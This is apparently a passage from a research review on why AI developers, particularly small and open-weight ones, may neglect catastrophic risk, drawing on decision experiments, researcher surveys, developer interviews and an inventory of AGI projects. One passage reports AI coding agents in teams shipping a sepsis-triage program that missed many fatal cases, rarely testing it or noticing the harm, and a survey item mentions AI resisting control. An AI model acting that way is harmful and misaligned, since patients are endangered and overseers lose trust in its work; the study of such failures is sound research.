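Researchers disagree about the reason. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the difference to sampling error. Someone who has tried a gamble only a few times has probably seen the rare loss less often than its true probability implies, or not at all. On this account, people may weigh their experience sensibly but have too little of it.

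A developer that has made 50 harmless releases is in this position. If each release had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 50 harmless releases in a row would be 0.9999^50, or 99.5%. If the risk were 1 in 100, the chance would still be 61%. A developer that initially considered these two risks equally likely should still give the greater one a probability of 38% after 50 harmless releases. To be reasonably confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 harmless releases.

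Even that assumes that each release is as dangerous as the last. A long record with weak models is little evidence of how safe it is to release the first model that can help someone make a nerve agent. EleutherAI's appeal to GPT-3's harmless record was more reasonable, because the group proposed to release models of about the same size.

A gambler who plays long enough will eventually lose 20 points, and small losses like this can correct the gambler's optimism. A developer might never get such a correction before a catastrophe. Near misses could provide one, but only if the developer hears about them, and people who download an open-weight model don't have to report what they did with it.

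### Students, developers and AI agents

Darley and Latané's participants were students, and most of Falk and colleagues' were too. The experiments are still good evidence that sharing responsibility can change what people do, but they can't show how much it changes the behaviour of a professional with a reputation to protect and colleagues who might notice. Falk and colleagues paid people in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know what they had chosen, whereas a company's release is far more public. A hobbyist who publishes a model under a username is closer to the students in anonymity.

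The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. A developer has much more than €10 to gain by going ahead, but might also do much more harm than killing eight mice. The insurance results suggest that some people dismiss small probabilities even when large sums are involved, though the participants weren't deciding whether to risk a million lives.

Fewer experiments have studied people who build AI, and the closest ones don't test whether having a small role makes people less careful. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Each looked for possible harms in one of their own projects, first without help and then after reading stories of how the project might hurt people. Some read ordinary stories, while others read stories designed to be severe and surprising, such as one about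 a maintenance system that neglects a rarely used elevator, trapping the disabled employee who depends on it.

Practitioners who read ordinary stories spent 8.3 minutes on the second task, up from 7.5 on the first. Those who read surprising stories increased their time from 5.4 minutes to 16.6, and found an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group. One participant first said that in his area of research "the societal harms are very low", and recorded no harms in the first task. After reading the stories, he acknowledged risks he had overlooked.

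Some practitioners, then, believe a project is harmless because they have never thought much about it, and an hour's exercise can change their minds. But the study was about unfair treatment and stereotyping, not catastrophes, and spending time looking for harms doesn't necessarily make a product safer. Stories chosen for their severity could also make people worry about dangers that their projects don't pose, and they wouldn't help a developer who was right that a limerick model was harmless.

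A programming experiment suggests that working with another person can sometimes make people more careful. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), participants used an AI assistant either alone or with a human partner. Those with a partner felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them, especially when the two shared the assistant, and took a smaller proportion of their code from the AI. Many linked this to the social side of working together. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore be weaker in a three-person team whose members work side by side than among developers who never meet.

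AI systems can show a similar pattern when they work as developers. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the task, any case the program missed was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and stay below a cost limit, but doing both was impossible, so they had to choose between safety and money. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders that ran on the same model.

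With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it, and these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and these behaviours explained them less well.

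The coders may have been following instructions, since each had a narrow assignment and only the manager had the whole task. That makes the experiment weak evidence about human psychology, but a volunteer who maintains one part of a model can be in a similar position. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and assign one coder, who could change anyone's code, to meet them.

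## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys can reach far more people who build AI than experiments can, and several since 2019 have covered researchers' views on the dangers of their field. Their main questions concern how dangerous AI is as a whole and who should make it safe, not how likely a respondent's own system is to cause a catastrophe. The results show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not whether those researchers neglect the danger their own work adds.

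### How dangerous researchers think AI is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

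On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations added no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

Some of the events the study counts as catastrophes might kill nobody. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. If a life is valued at $10 million, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so an expert who gave cyberattacks a high figure may have been thinking mainly of money. The researchers also point out that they did not estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated, so the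 18 figures can't be combined into one. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the outcomes were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%.

These experts may be more worried than most, because they specialise in AI risks and each rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though at least one set its threshold at 800 million deaths.

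AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly 14% took part.

The study's 2024 preprint describes three versions of a question about extinction, and each participant saw only one. In the first, participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covered only cases where this outcome resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI, and a third covered only the next 100 years. Among the 1,321 people who answered the first version, the median estimate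 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If others declined for the same reason, the survey's figures are too high. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance, but within a group, those who declined may still have been less worried than those who answered.

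A more extreme example of self-selection is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be more worried than most researchers.

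The wording of a question can greatly change researchers' forecasts. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that researchers' forecasts of the distant future are rough. A researcher's estimate of their own tiny chance of causing a catastrophe might be even rougher.

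AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the researchers surveyed in 2023 as the human benchmark for 241 language models' answers to the same question.

However, few AI researchers name existential risk when they can give any worry they like. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey from the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, of whom 7.6% started the survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4% were about keeping AI under human control or aligned with human values. Malicious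 use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%) were all more common.

This result is compatible with the one from AI Impacts. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. Some of those who wrote about malicious use may also have had weapons in mind. Karanam, who read and coded the answers by hand, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of them gave specific examples. The 3% is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers think a catastrophe is possible.

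Some AI researchers worried about catastrophes before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They analysed answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of the group they wanted to reach. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme. The question covered only decisions made by AI systems, so it may have left out cases such as a person using a model to make a nerve agent.

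Many researchers who think AI could be catastrophic are still optimistic about it. In the 2022 survey, 23% agreed both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would be good for the world overall. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought AI that could outperform people at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Because these people expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, they have a reason to keep building AI even if they don't think their own contribution to the danger is negligible.

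### Why some researchers are less concerned

A developer may think its own system is safe because it thinks nearly all AI is safe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such views. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 of them (10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

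| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI that outperforms the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

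If every respondent rated the first two statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. That is reasonable, since a person can think that others exaggerate a risk and that it still deserves attention. However, agreeing that researchers in general should be concerned doesn't commit anyone to spending a month testing their own model.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters, with some people seeing AI as a tool that its users could control and others seeing it as an agent that might resist control. Those who saw it as a tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and wanted advanced AI sooner. A small developer with this view would have little reason to do safety work, but not because it was small, since it would presumably think that the leading laboratories' models were safe too.

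Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that explaining the concepts clearly would help. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their concern may have come first. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who are both concerned and well informed, and they may account for some of the correlation.

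### Who researchers think should act

The experts in the 2025 Delphi study also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high for most of them. The experts rated users as moderately responsible at most, and mostly gave a 2 or 3 to members of the public and others whom AI affects indirectly. They nevertheless considered users and those indirectly affected the most vulnerable.

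The study had a separate category for specialised developers, which build AI for particular applications or industries. Their median vulnerability ratings were mostly 3 or 4, because they could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. The study's conclusions don't place them among the groups with primary responsibility. But one panellist rated both kinds of developer as primarily responsible, reasoning that both decide how a model is designed.

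Specialised developers can be large. The category would include both the chemistry team and a large company that makes AI for hospitals. A volunteer group that set out to build a general language model, as EleutherAI did, would count as a general-purpose developer. The ratings also combined whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and how much it contributes to the harm. A group could therefore score low because it has little power to help, even if the experts thought it had a duty to try.

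Only nine panellists worked at leading AI companies, compared with 102 at universities, so the high ratings for general-purpose developers are mostly outsiders' views of what those companies should do. Employment may well affect such judgements. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly.

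One Delphi panellist compared AI to social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are the best place to intervene. A small team might take this as permission to leave safety to the laboratory that made its base model. For the most severe risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* partly supports that view, arguing that action by the firms and people who use a model would come too late or be too small. But the laboratory can't test changes that the team hasn't made yet. The study also warns that responsibility shared among many can become "responsibility held by none", and recommends that other groups add to the work of the main developers and governments rather than replace it.

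However, one expert, writing about discrimination, thought that users should bear more responsibility than the developers of general-purpose models. The expert argued that if knife-makers were to blame for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives, and violent people would use clubs instead.

In the University College London survey, two thirds of researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. But nearly a quarter of the answers about their greatest worry concerned what other people do with AI, such as using it maliciously or trusting it blindly. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for how people use the results. The survey's full report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds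 that researchers wanted the public involved at later stages but not earlier ones.

None of these results comes very close to showing that researchers think preventing harm is somebody else's job, though this one comes closest. A worry about misuse can make a developer more careful. The chemistry team would have a better reason to test its model if it feared that somebody might use the model to make a nerve agent.

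Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in autumn 2019, and 524 of the 3,030 they contacted (17%) responded. Of the respondents, 68% thought that AI safety should have a higher priority, and 59% supported review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact". Taken literally, "some chance" includes one in a million, though respondents may have been thinking of more obvious dangers.

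In 2019, 22% of respondents said that researchers must share the trained model every time they publish, while 84% said that they must share a general description of their methods. In the 2024 survey, most researchers agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source, a term the survey left undefined. The questions are too different to show that opinion changed, but a developer who publishes weights today can expect many colleagues to approve.

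Michael and colleagues asked whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways, and 59% of respondents said it was. Respondents also predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, by choosing one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The midpoints of the chosen ranges averaged 57%. Predictions on other topics were much less accurate. Respondents predicted that 47% would think larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did.

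Researchers who release easily misused systems are therefore probably not doing so out of a mistaken belief that few colleagues would object. They may belong to the 41% who see nothing unethical in it, or they may not think their own system is easily misused. A developer who believes its model is almost certainly harmless can sincerely agree that releasing an easily misused one would be wrong.

### Researchers' own share of the danger

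A researcher's estimate of the total chance of an AI catastrophe only sets an upper limit on the chance that any one developer causes it. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5%. A researcher who gives that answer and thinks that 10,000 developers contribute equally and independently to the danger should put each developer's chance at about five in a million. If they think that only five leading laboratories could cause a catastrophe, each laboratory's chance is about 1% and everybody else's is zero. They may also fear that their own project accounts for most of the 5%.

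A researcher can thus be very concerned about AI and still think their own chance of building a dangerous system is negligible. But high concern is not evidence that they think this, or that they neglect safety, because none of these results links researchers' beliefs to how much testing they do. Low concern is only slightly more informative, because a researcher who thinks AI could never cause a catastrophe must think the same of their own system, but may still test it for other reasons.

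In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Fewer may actually do so. A decision to build weapons is also much easier to recognise as a moral problem than a small chance that a chemistry model will help a murderer.

The University College London survey provides a little indirect evidence about the replaceability argument. In it, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. Those who agreed were much more likely than other respondents to want AI developed as quickly as possible, even though they were also more likely to name existential risk or keeping AI under control as their greatest worry. Some may have reasoned that holding back would be pointless. But enthusiasm for AI could make people both expect AGI and want it soon. Believing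 that somebody will build AGI is also different from believing that a rival would release the same model next week.

A better survey would ask developers for the chance that any AI system will cause a catastrophe in the next five years, the chance that their own will, and how much they spend on testing. It could also borrow from Michael and colleagues by asking about other developers of the same kind. Suppose 1,000 similar developers estimated their own chances at one in a million on average, but the average for the whole group at one in 10,000. Both figures could not be right, because the average of the developers' true chances is the group's average. The result would show that the developers were too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about one another, but it would not show which.

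The survey would also have to reach small developers, including those who never publish. Samples of published researchers include many academic groups, some of which are small developers. In the University College London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. But these samples would miss someone who modifies open-weight models under a username and never writes a paper. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's inventories of AGI projects include some unpublished start-ups, but they are based on public statements, not on surveys of what developers believe.

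## What developers say in interviews

Interviews can reveal more than surveys about why developers skip safety work. Interviewers have asked small groups of developers, including some who publish open-weight models, about the harm their own work might do. In every study, developers said preventing harm was somebody else's job. The argument that harm is too unlikely to matter came up less often, except among university researchers.

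### Passing responsibility along the chain

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI. Seven contributed to open-source projects, four were university researchers, and the rest worked at companies ranging from small start-ups to multinationals. Participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it.

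Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large programs into self-contained modules, which other programmers can use knowing only what goes in and what comes out. A company can build a translation service on somebody else's model, for instance, without knowing how that model works. This saves time and lets people specialise. But Widder and Nafus argue that developers come to think about people in the same way, treating whoever uses the module next, or gets hurt by it, as a detail they needn't consider.

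Widder and Nafus describe three participants at different points in the chain. The one furthest upstream was a university researcher who had developed a procedure for improving machine-learning models. He thought its applications were nearly endless. When the interviewer asked whether any of them would concern him, he could think only of the general ways in which people abuse machine learning. He did not believe his procedure added anything to what "you could do normally with any machine learning algorithm". He was in effect claiming that it added no risk, and they reply that a better procedure also makes harmful systems work better. One participant at this end of the chain compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment. If a customer's pipe ended up as a gun barrel, he didn't know how to stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

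An engineer in the middle of the development chain combined existing open-source components into translation demos and performance tests, and published them. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had built on, because it was open source. He also didn't think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because his audience wanted performance figures and any engineer who turned his work into a real product would already know about bias. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

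The third participant was the technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality services for defence clients. He was much closer to the users, but program managers dealt with the customers, which allowed him to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company was changing its procedures to keep him out of customer conversations altogether. It did vet its customers, though, and he thought his app was too specialised for anyone to misuse by accident.

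These men worked on unrelated products, so their interviews can't show whether the next person in any chain did the checking, though sometimes that person probably does. Leaving a job to someone else is reasonable if that person has agreed to do it and has the time, but several participants described teams where nobody met both conditions. One said he had no time set aside for responsible AI and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Other teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors, one of whom was frustrated at having to finish tasks his temporary team had left undone.

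Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, found a similar pattern among six people at five companies. All six said that considering ethics was useful but that their development practices did not include it. Even those who worked hard to prevent harm thought that the main responsibility lay with users, such as doctors, who should make their own informed decisions. Yet they also thought that users wouldn't benefit from technical details about the system, so they were relying on users to catch the mistakes of a system those users didn't understand.

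Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy about who should be accountable when AI fails. Their paper, *Many hands make many fingers to point*, describes how the problem of many hands leaves users without deep knowledge of a system unable to challenge its results, even when it affects their lives. Many of the 26 were not developers, so the study is weaker evidence about how developers justify their own choices.

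Some developers did act on their concerns, even though they didn't fully control the outcome. A client asked one of Widder and Nafus's participants to build a system that tracked the movements of garment workers. She watched videos of people who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client lost interest. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. Anyone with enough skill could still build such a system, but it would take more work.

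### The face-swapping project

Volunteers who give their software away have even less control over it. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people, including leaders, moderators and users, from an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. According to a 2019 estimate, 96% of the deepfakes online were pornography made without consent. The project publicly opposed such uses, but its members gave several reasons why they couldn't prevent them.

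One reason was the project's licence, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose, a right the free-software movement calls "Freedom 0". A leader who had helped choose the licence said of misuse, "we can't do anything about that". By then the licence was hard to change because many past contributors, some of them anonymous, would have had to consent. The leaders had discussed adding a filter to block pornography or a watermark to identify fakes, but anybody could remove these from open code. One leader also feared that people would switch to an unrestricted copy of the software run by a community without ethical rules.

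Several participants said the software was only a tool. One asked whether anybody would blame Photoshop if a person used it to put someone's face on another body. Like the argument from Freedom 0, this argument doesn't depend on misuse being unlikely, and the project's leaders knew misuse happened. One of them had seen signs of pornographic use in crash reports, and he kept using the reports because they helped him improve the software.

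Others made the replaceability argument. One participant, who thought bans would not work, said, "This genie's out of the bottle". When asked about the likelihood that somebody had used the software to try to influence an election, a leader replied that whoever did so would otherwise have used a different program, and that the technology would have arrived "whether or not I participated".

Rival programs did exist, so the leader had a point. But another participant thought that built-in restrictions would "stop a lot of people already". He said that most people who wanted to make abusive videos cared only about the result and didn't understand how the software worked, and that only very good programmers could remove a restriction. If he was right, the replaceability argument was much weaker for casual users than for experts, and the project could have prevented some abuse, though not all.

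The project used some of its influence to discourage unethical uses. Its leaders published a statement against them, banned even the discussion of sexual content from their forums, expelled people who asked for help with it, and refused to give them technical support. Making a convincing deepfake took skill and a lot of manual work, so withholding help probably deterred some users, although nobody measured how many.

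The developers were motivated partly by conscience, and many participants spoke about the importance of consent. They were also concerned about the project's reputation. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted its code, had put it behind a login page. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. A volunteer project may have no assets for a court to take, but the websites that host it and help people find it can still put pressure on it. Widder and colleagues chose this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so others may do less. One rival's page, for example, linked directly to a pornography site.

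### Developers who publish open-weight models

The people most like the chemistry team appear in *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of how developers document the models they publish. It is based on interviews with 17 developers who had put generative AI models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Fifteen of them fine-tuned or distilled models, and the other two built base models.

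Some developers passed responsibility to the people whose work they built on. One admitted that his models might treat men and women differently, but saw no need to report it because he had used a public dataset whose problems people already knew about. He added that "there might be people who are doing it for specific things". Other developers left the checking to users. One, at a start-up that makes small, efficient models, told users to check the quality themselves for their own applications.

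A few developers worried that describing proper uses would make them liable for improper ones. One, who makes models for writing stories, wanted a licence under which the owner takes no responsibility for anything users do. He said that documentation wouldn't prevent misuse and that "I don't have any control over who is abusing it". Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into the description of every model it released, so people would know that "we just provide the files".

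Lack of knowledge was also a common obstacle. A university developer said that people who build models have no training in testing them for harmful content and "don't really know where to start". His team tried some informal tests, but could write only general warnings. Another developer's organisation had an ethics team, which tried to make the model produce offensive content and then helped to write the section on its risks, the only section that the developers hadn't written themselves. The difference suggests that some developers would do more with expert help.

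Expert help wouldn't be enough for every developer. The start-up developer thought he could probably measure his models' biases and false statements, but his company had put efficiency first because it could market that. Developers who documented risks thoroughly got little reward for it. Two of them said users hardly engaged with the risk sections or thought them unnecessary.

Small developers might get some of the help they need from one another. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) describes interviews by Linaker and colleagues with developers of prominent open models, who already collaborate on datasets, benchmarks and computing. Developers could share a test of a model's knowledge of chemical weapons in the same way. It would help a team that doesn't know how to test its model, but a team that thinks testing is the user's job might never run it.

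None of the developers whom Tang and colleagues quote said they left out risks because serious harm was too unlikely. But the interviews were about documentation, and people who volunteer to discuss documentation probably care about it more than most. Developers who have never thought about a model's dangers would be less likely to volunteer, and might be more likely to call those dangers negligible.

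### How often developers say that harm is too unlikely

The best evidence that developers dismiss small chances comes from universities. In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers in North America, nine of whom worked mainly on AI. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively, and four said they spent no time on it at all. Eighteen of the 20 had already seen their own research have unintended consequences, so inexperience does not explain why they were not proactive.

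Nearly all the researchers said their technology was still at too early a stage for misuse to do enough harm to need attention. One language researcher said that anyone who wanted to generate fake news on a large scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". Of anything in these studies, this reasoning is the closest to the chemistry team's first premise, but the researchers were also leaving the problem for later, when somebody might develop their work into a product. None of them could say at what stage a project would need checking, so a researcher could put off the check until after the release.

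Developers can badly misjudge who will use a system. One participant's team put a prototype online and expected few people to try it, as was usual for research demos. The prototype received more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics, and finally issued a public disclaimer.

The participants had other reasons for not looking ahead. Some relied on the ethics boards that review research on human subjects, but American rules don't allow those boards to consider a project's effects on society. Others thought their good intentions made harm less likely. Many lacked a method for anticipating problems or felt they had to publish quickly. Some students assumed their supervisors would already have noticed any dangers, while some faculty members thought ethics courses had prepared the students to deal with them. These other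 reasons make it hard to say how much difference the low estimate of harm made. A researcher who came to think harm was likely might still lack the time or skill to investigate it.

Some developers in industry accepted a small risk of harm but still took precautions. Vakkuri and colleagues list accepting "the (small) odds of harm" among the responses of two of their six participants, one working on healthcare and the other on vehicles. The healthcare developer talked to customers about how to reduce the danger, and the vehicle developer aimed to build a system that would do less harm than a human in the same situation.

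The healthcare developer also said that the debate about AI ethics didn't affect most companies, "excluding maybe Google and some others", because their AI was not advanced enough to require it. This is very close to the view that precaution is the responsibility of the few leading developers. But the developer worked under strict medical regulations, and said that people in the company thought about ethics less because the rules already covered so much. A volunteer who publishes a chemistry model may hold the same view with no such rules in place.

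Some members of the face-swapping project argued that deepfakes weren't realistic enough to do serious damage. One, who had put President Biden's face into a comic video, thought nobody with a political agenda would put in more effort than he had, so a fake was not "going to change the direction of a country". Yet the project's leaders were working to make the results more realistic. A risk estimate that is correct for one version of a system can become wrong when its developers improve the system.

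Taken together, the five studies that describe how developers reason cover 81 interviews. None set out to count how many people gave each reason, but a rough comparison is possible:

| Reason for not acting | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Somebody else should deal with it | Prominent in all five studies |
| Developers can't control what users do | Four studies, and especially the face-swapping project |
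| Developers don't know how to find the dangers | Three studies, especially Tang and colleagues and Do and colleagues |
| Somebody else would build it anyway | Mainly the face-swapping project |
| Harm is unlikely or would be small | Nearly all of Do and colleagues' researchers, and a few people in three other studies |

"Not my job" therefore has broader support than "too unlikely". Better risk estimates would be most useful for developers who give the last reason in the table. A developer who already expects some misuse, but thinks users should be held responsible for it, could accept a much higher estimate without changing what they do.

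People's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Someone who skipped a test to save time might later say that testing was the client's responsibility, because that sounds better. To encourage honesty, Do and colleagues asked participants about habits in their laboratories and fields as well as their own habits, so that nobody would feel accused, and Vakkuri and colleagues mostly asked practical questions rather than asking about ethics directly. But people can also be sincerely wrong about their motives, as the bystanders in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment seem to have been.

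A bigger difficulty is that these developers were mostly talking about biased outputs, false statements, fake news and pornography. Some of these harms are too common to call unlikely, which may be one reason why developers so rarely dismiss a harm as "too unlikely". They might use that argument far more often about a nerve agent. But Vakkuri and colleagues found that developers felt more personally responsible when their system could physically hurt someone, so the thought of mass death might make them more careful.

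The largest set of interviews, Vael Gates's *Interviews*, deals more directly with catastrophe. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke with 97 AI researchers, focusing on the risks of advanced AI. Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences, which avoids some of the bias of recruiting through friends and online communities. Eighty-three agreed to share anonymised transcripts. Because the conversations were about AI and the future of the field, they are, like the surveys, weak evidence about how researchers see their own share of the danger.

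## How many small projects there are, and how close they come to the leading models

A small developer may be right that it is unlikely to build dangerous AI. That depends on what its AI can do, and a project's record is better evidence of this than its developers' opinions. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has twice tried to list every project that aims to build AGI, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. The 2020 edition found 72, in 37 countries.

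Most of the increase came from better searching. For the second edition, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They now count at least 70 projects that were already active in 2017. Of the 39 projects that appeared only on the second list, 25 had about five full-time workers or fewer, and none had more than about 30. Small projects are evidently the easiest to miss, the researchers searched mainly in English, and six of the 72 projects were at work in 2017 before they had a public website, so 72 is a minimum.

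### What the projects said about safety

The researchers read each project's websites, papers and interviews, then classified it by attributes such as its size, its type of institution and its engagement with safety. Of the 72 projects, 18 were "active", meaning they had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe. Another 12 were "moderate", meaning they acknowledged the problem but had no such efforts, and 4 were "dismissive", meaning they argued that the concerns were misguided. The other 38 had published too little on the subject to classify.

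If being small leads developers to neglect safety, the smallest projects should be active least often. GCRI doesn't make this comparison, but its entry for each project gives both attributes:

| Full-time staff (approximate) | Projects | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 30 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 to 30 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
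| More than 30 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Only 13% of the smallest projects were active on safety, compared with 33% of the rest. This fits the worry about small developers, but the evidence is weak, because a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if size made no difference. Some of the smallest projects were one person's hobby, with little more than a page of code to read, so the researchers could infer little from finding no mention of safety. They also found no mention of it from three of the six largest projects, including Microsoft's. The gap may also reflect something other than size, since Baum found in 2017 that academic projects were less likely to be active on safety than corporate ones.

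The labels are also based on what projects said, and a project could get a good one with little effort. Cognitive Science & Solutions counted as active because it described its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Susaro counted as active because it promised systems that could hardly become unfriendly, although its founder had called AGI doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent". These statements don't show how much testing any project did, and a project that made none may have done some testing in private.

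None of the four dismissive projects was on record as saying it was too small to be dangerous. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta, said he didn't see machine intelligence "posing any threat to humanity". Cerenaut Research thought talk of runaway AI distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Both dismissed the danger of AGI in general, as some researchers in Field's survey did.

Several projects claimed far more power than they had. ORBAI intended to reach AGI by 2025, and Kimera announced in 2016 that it had the first AGI ready for commercial use. Such claims may have been marketing, but a developer who really expects to build AGI within a few years can't also think its work is too weak to matter. The creator of the Binary Neurons Network, a small Russian project, published his code even though he wrote that AI was "certainly unsafe" and that people's only hope was for it to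 take pity on them.

### What became of the 72 projects

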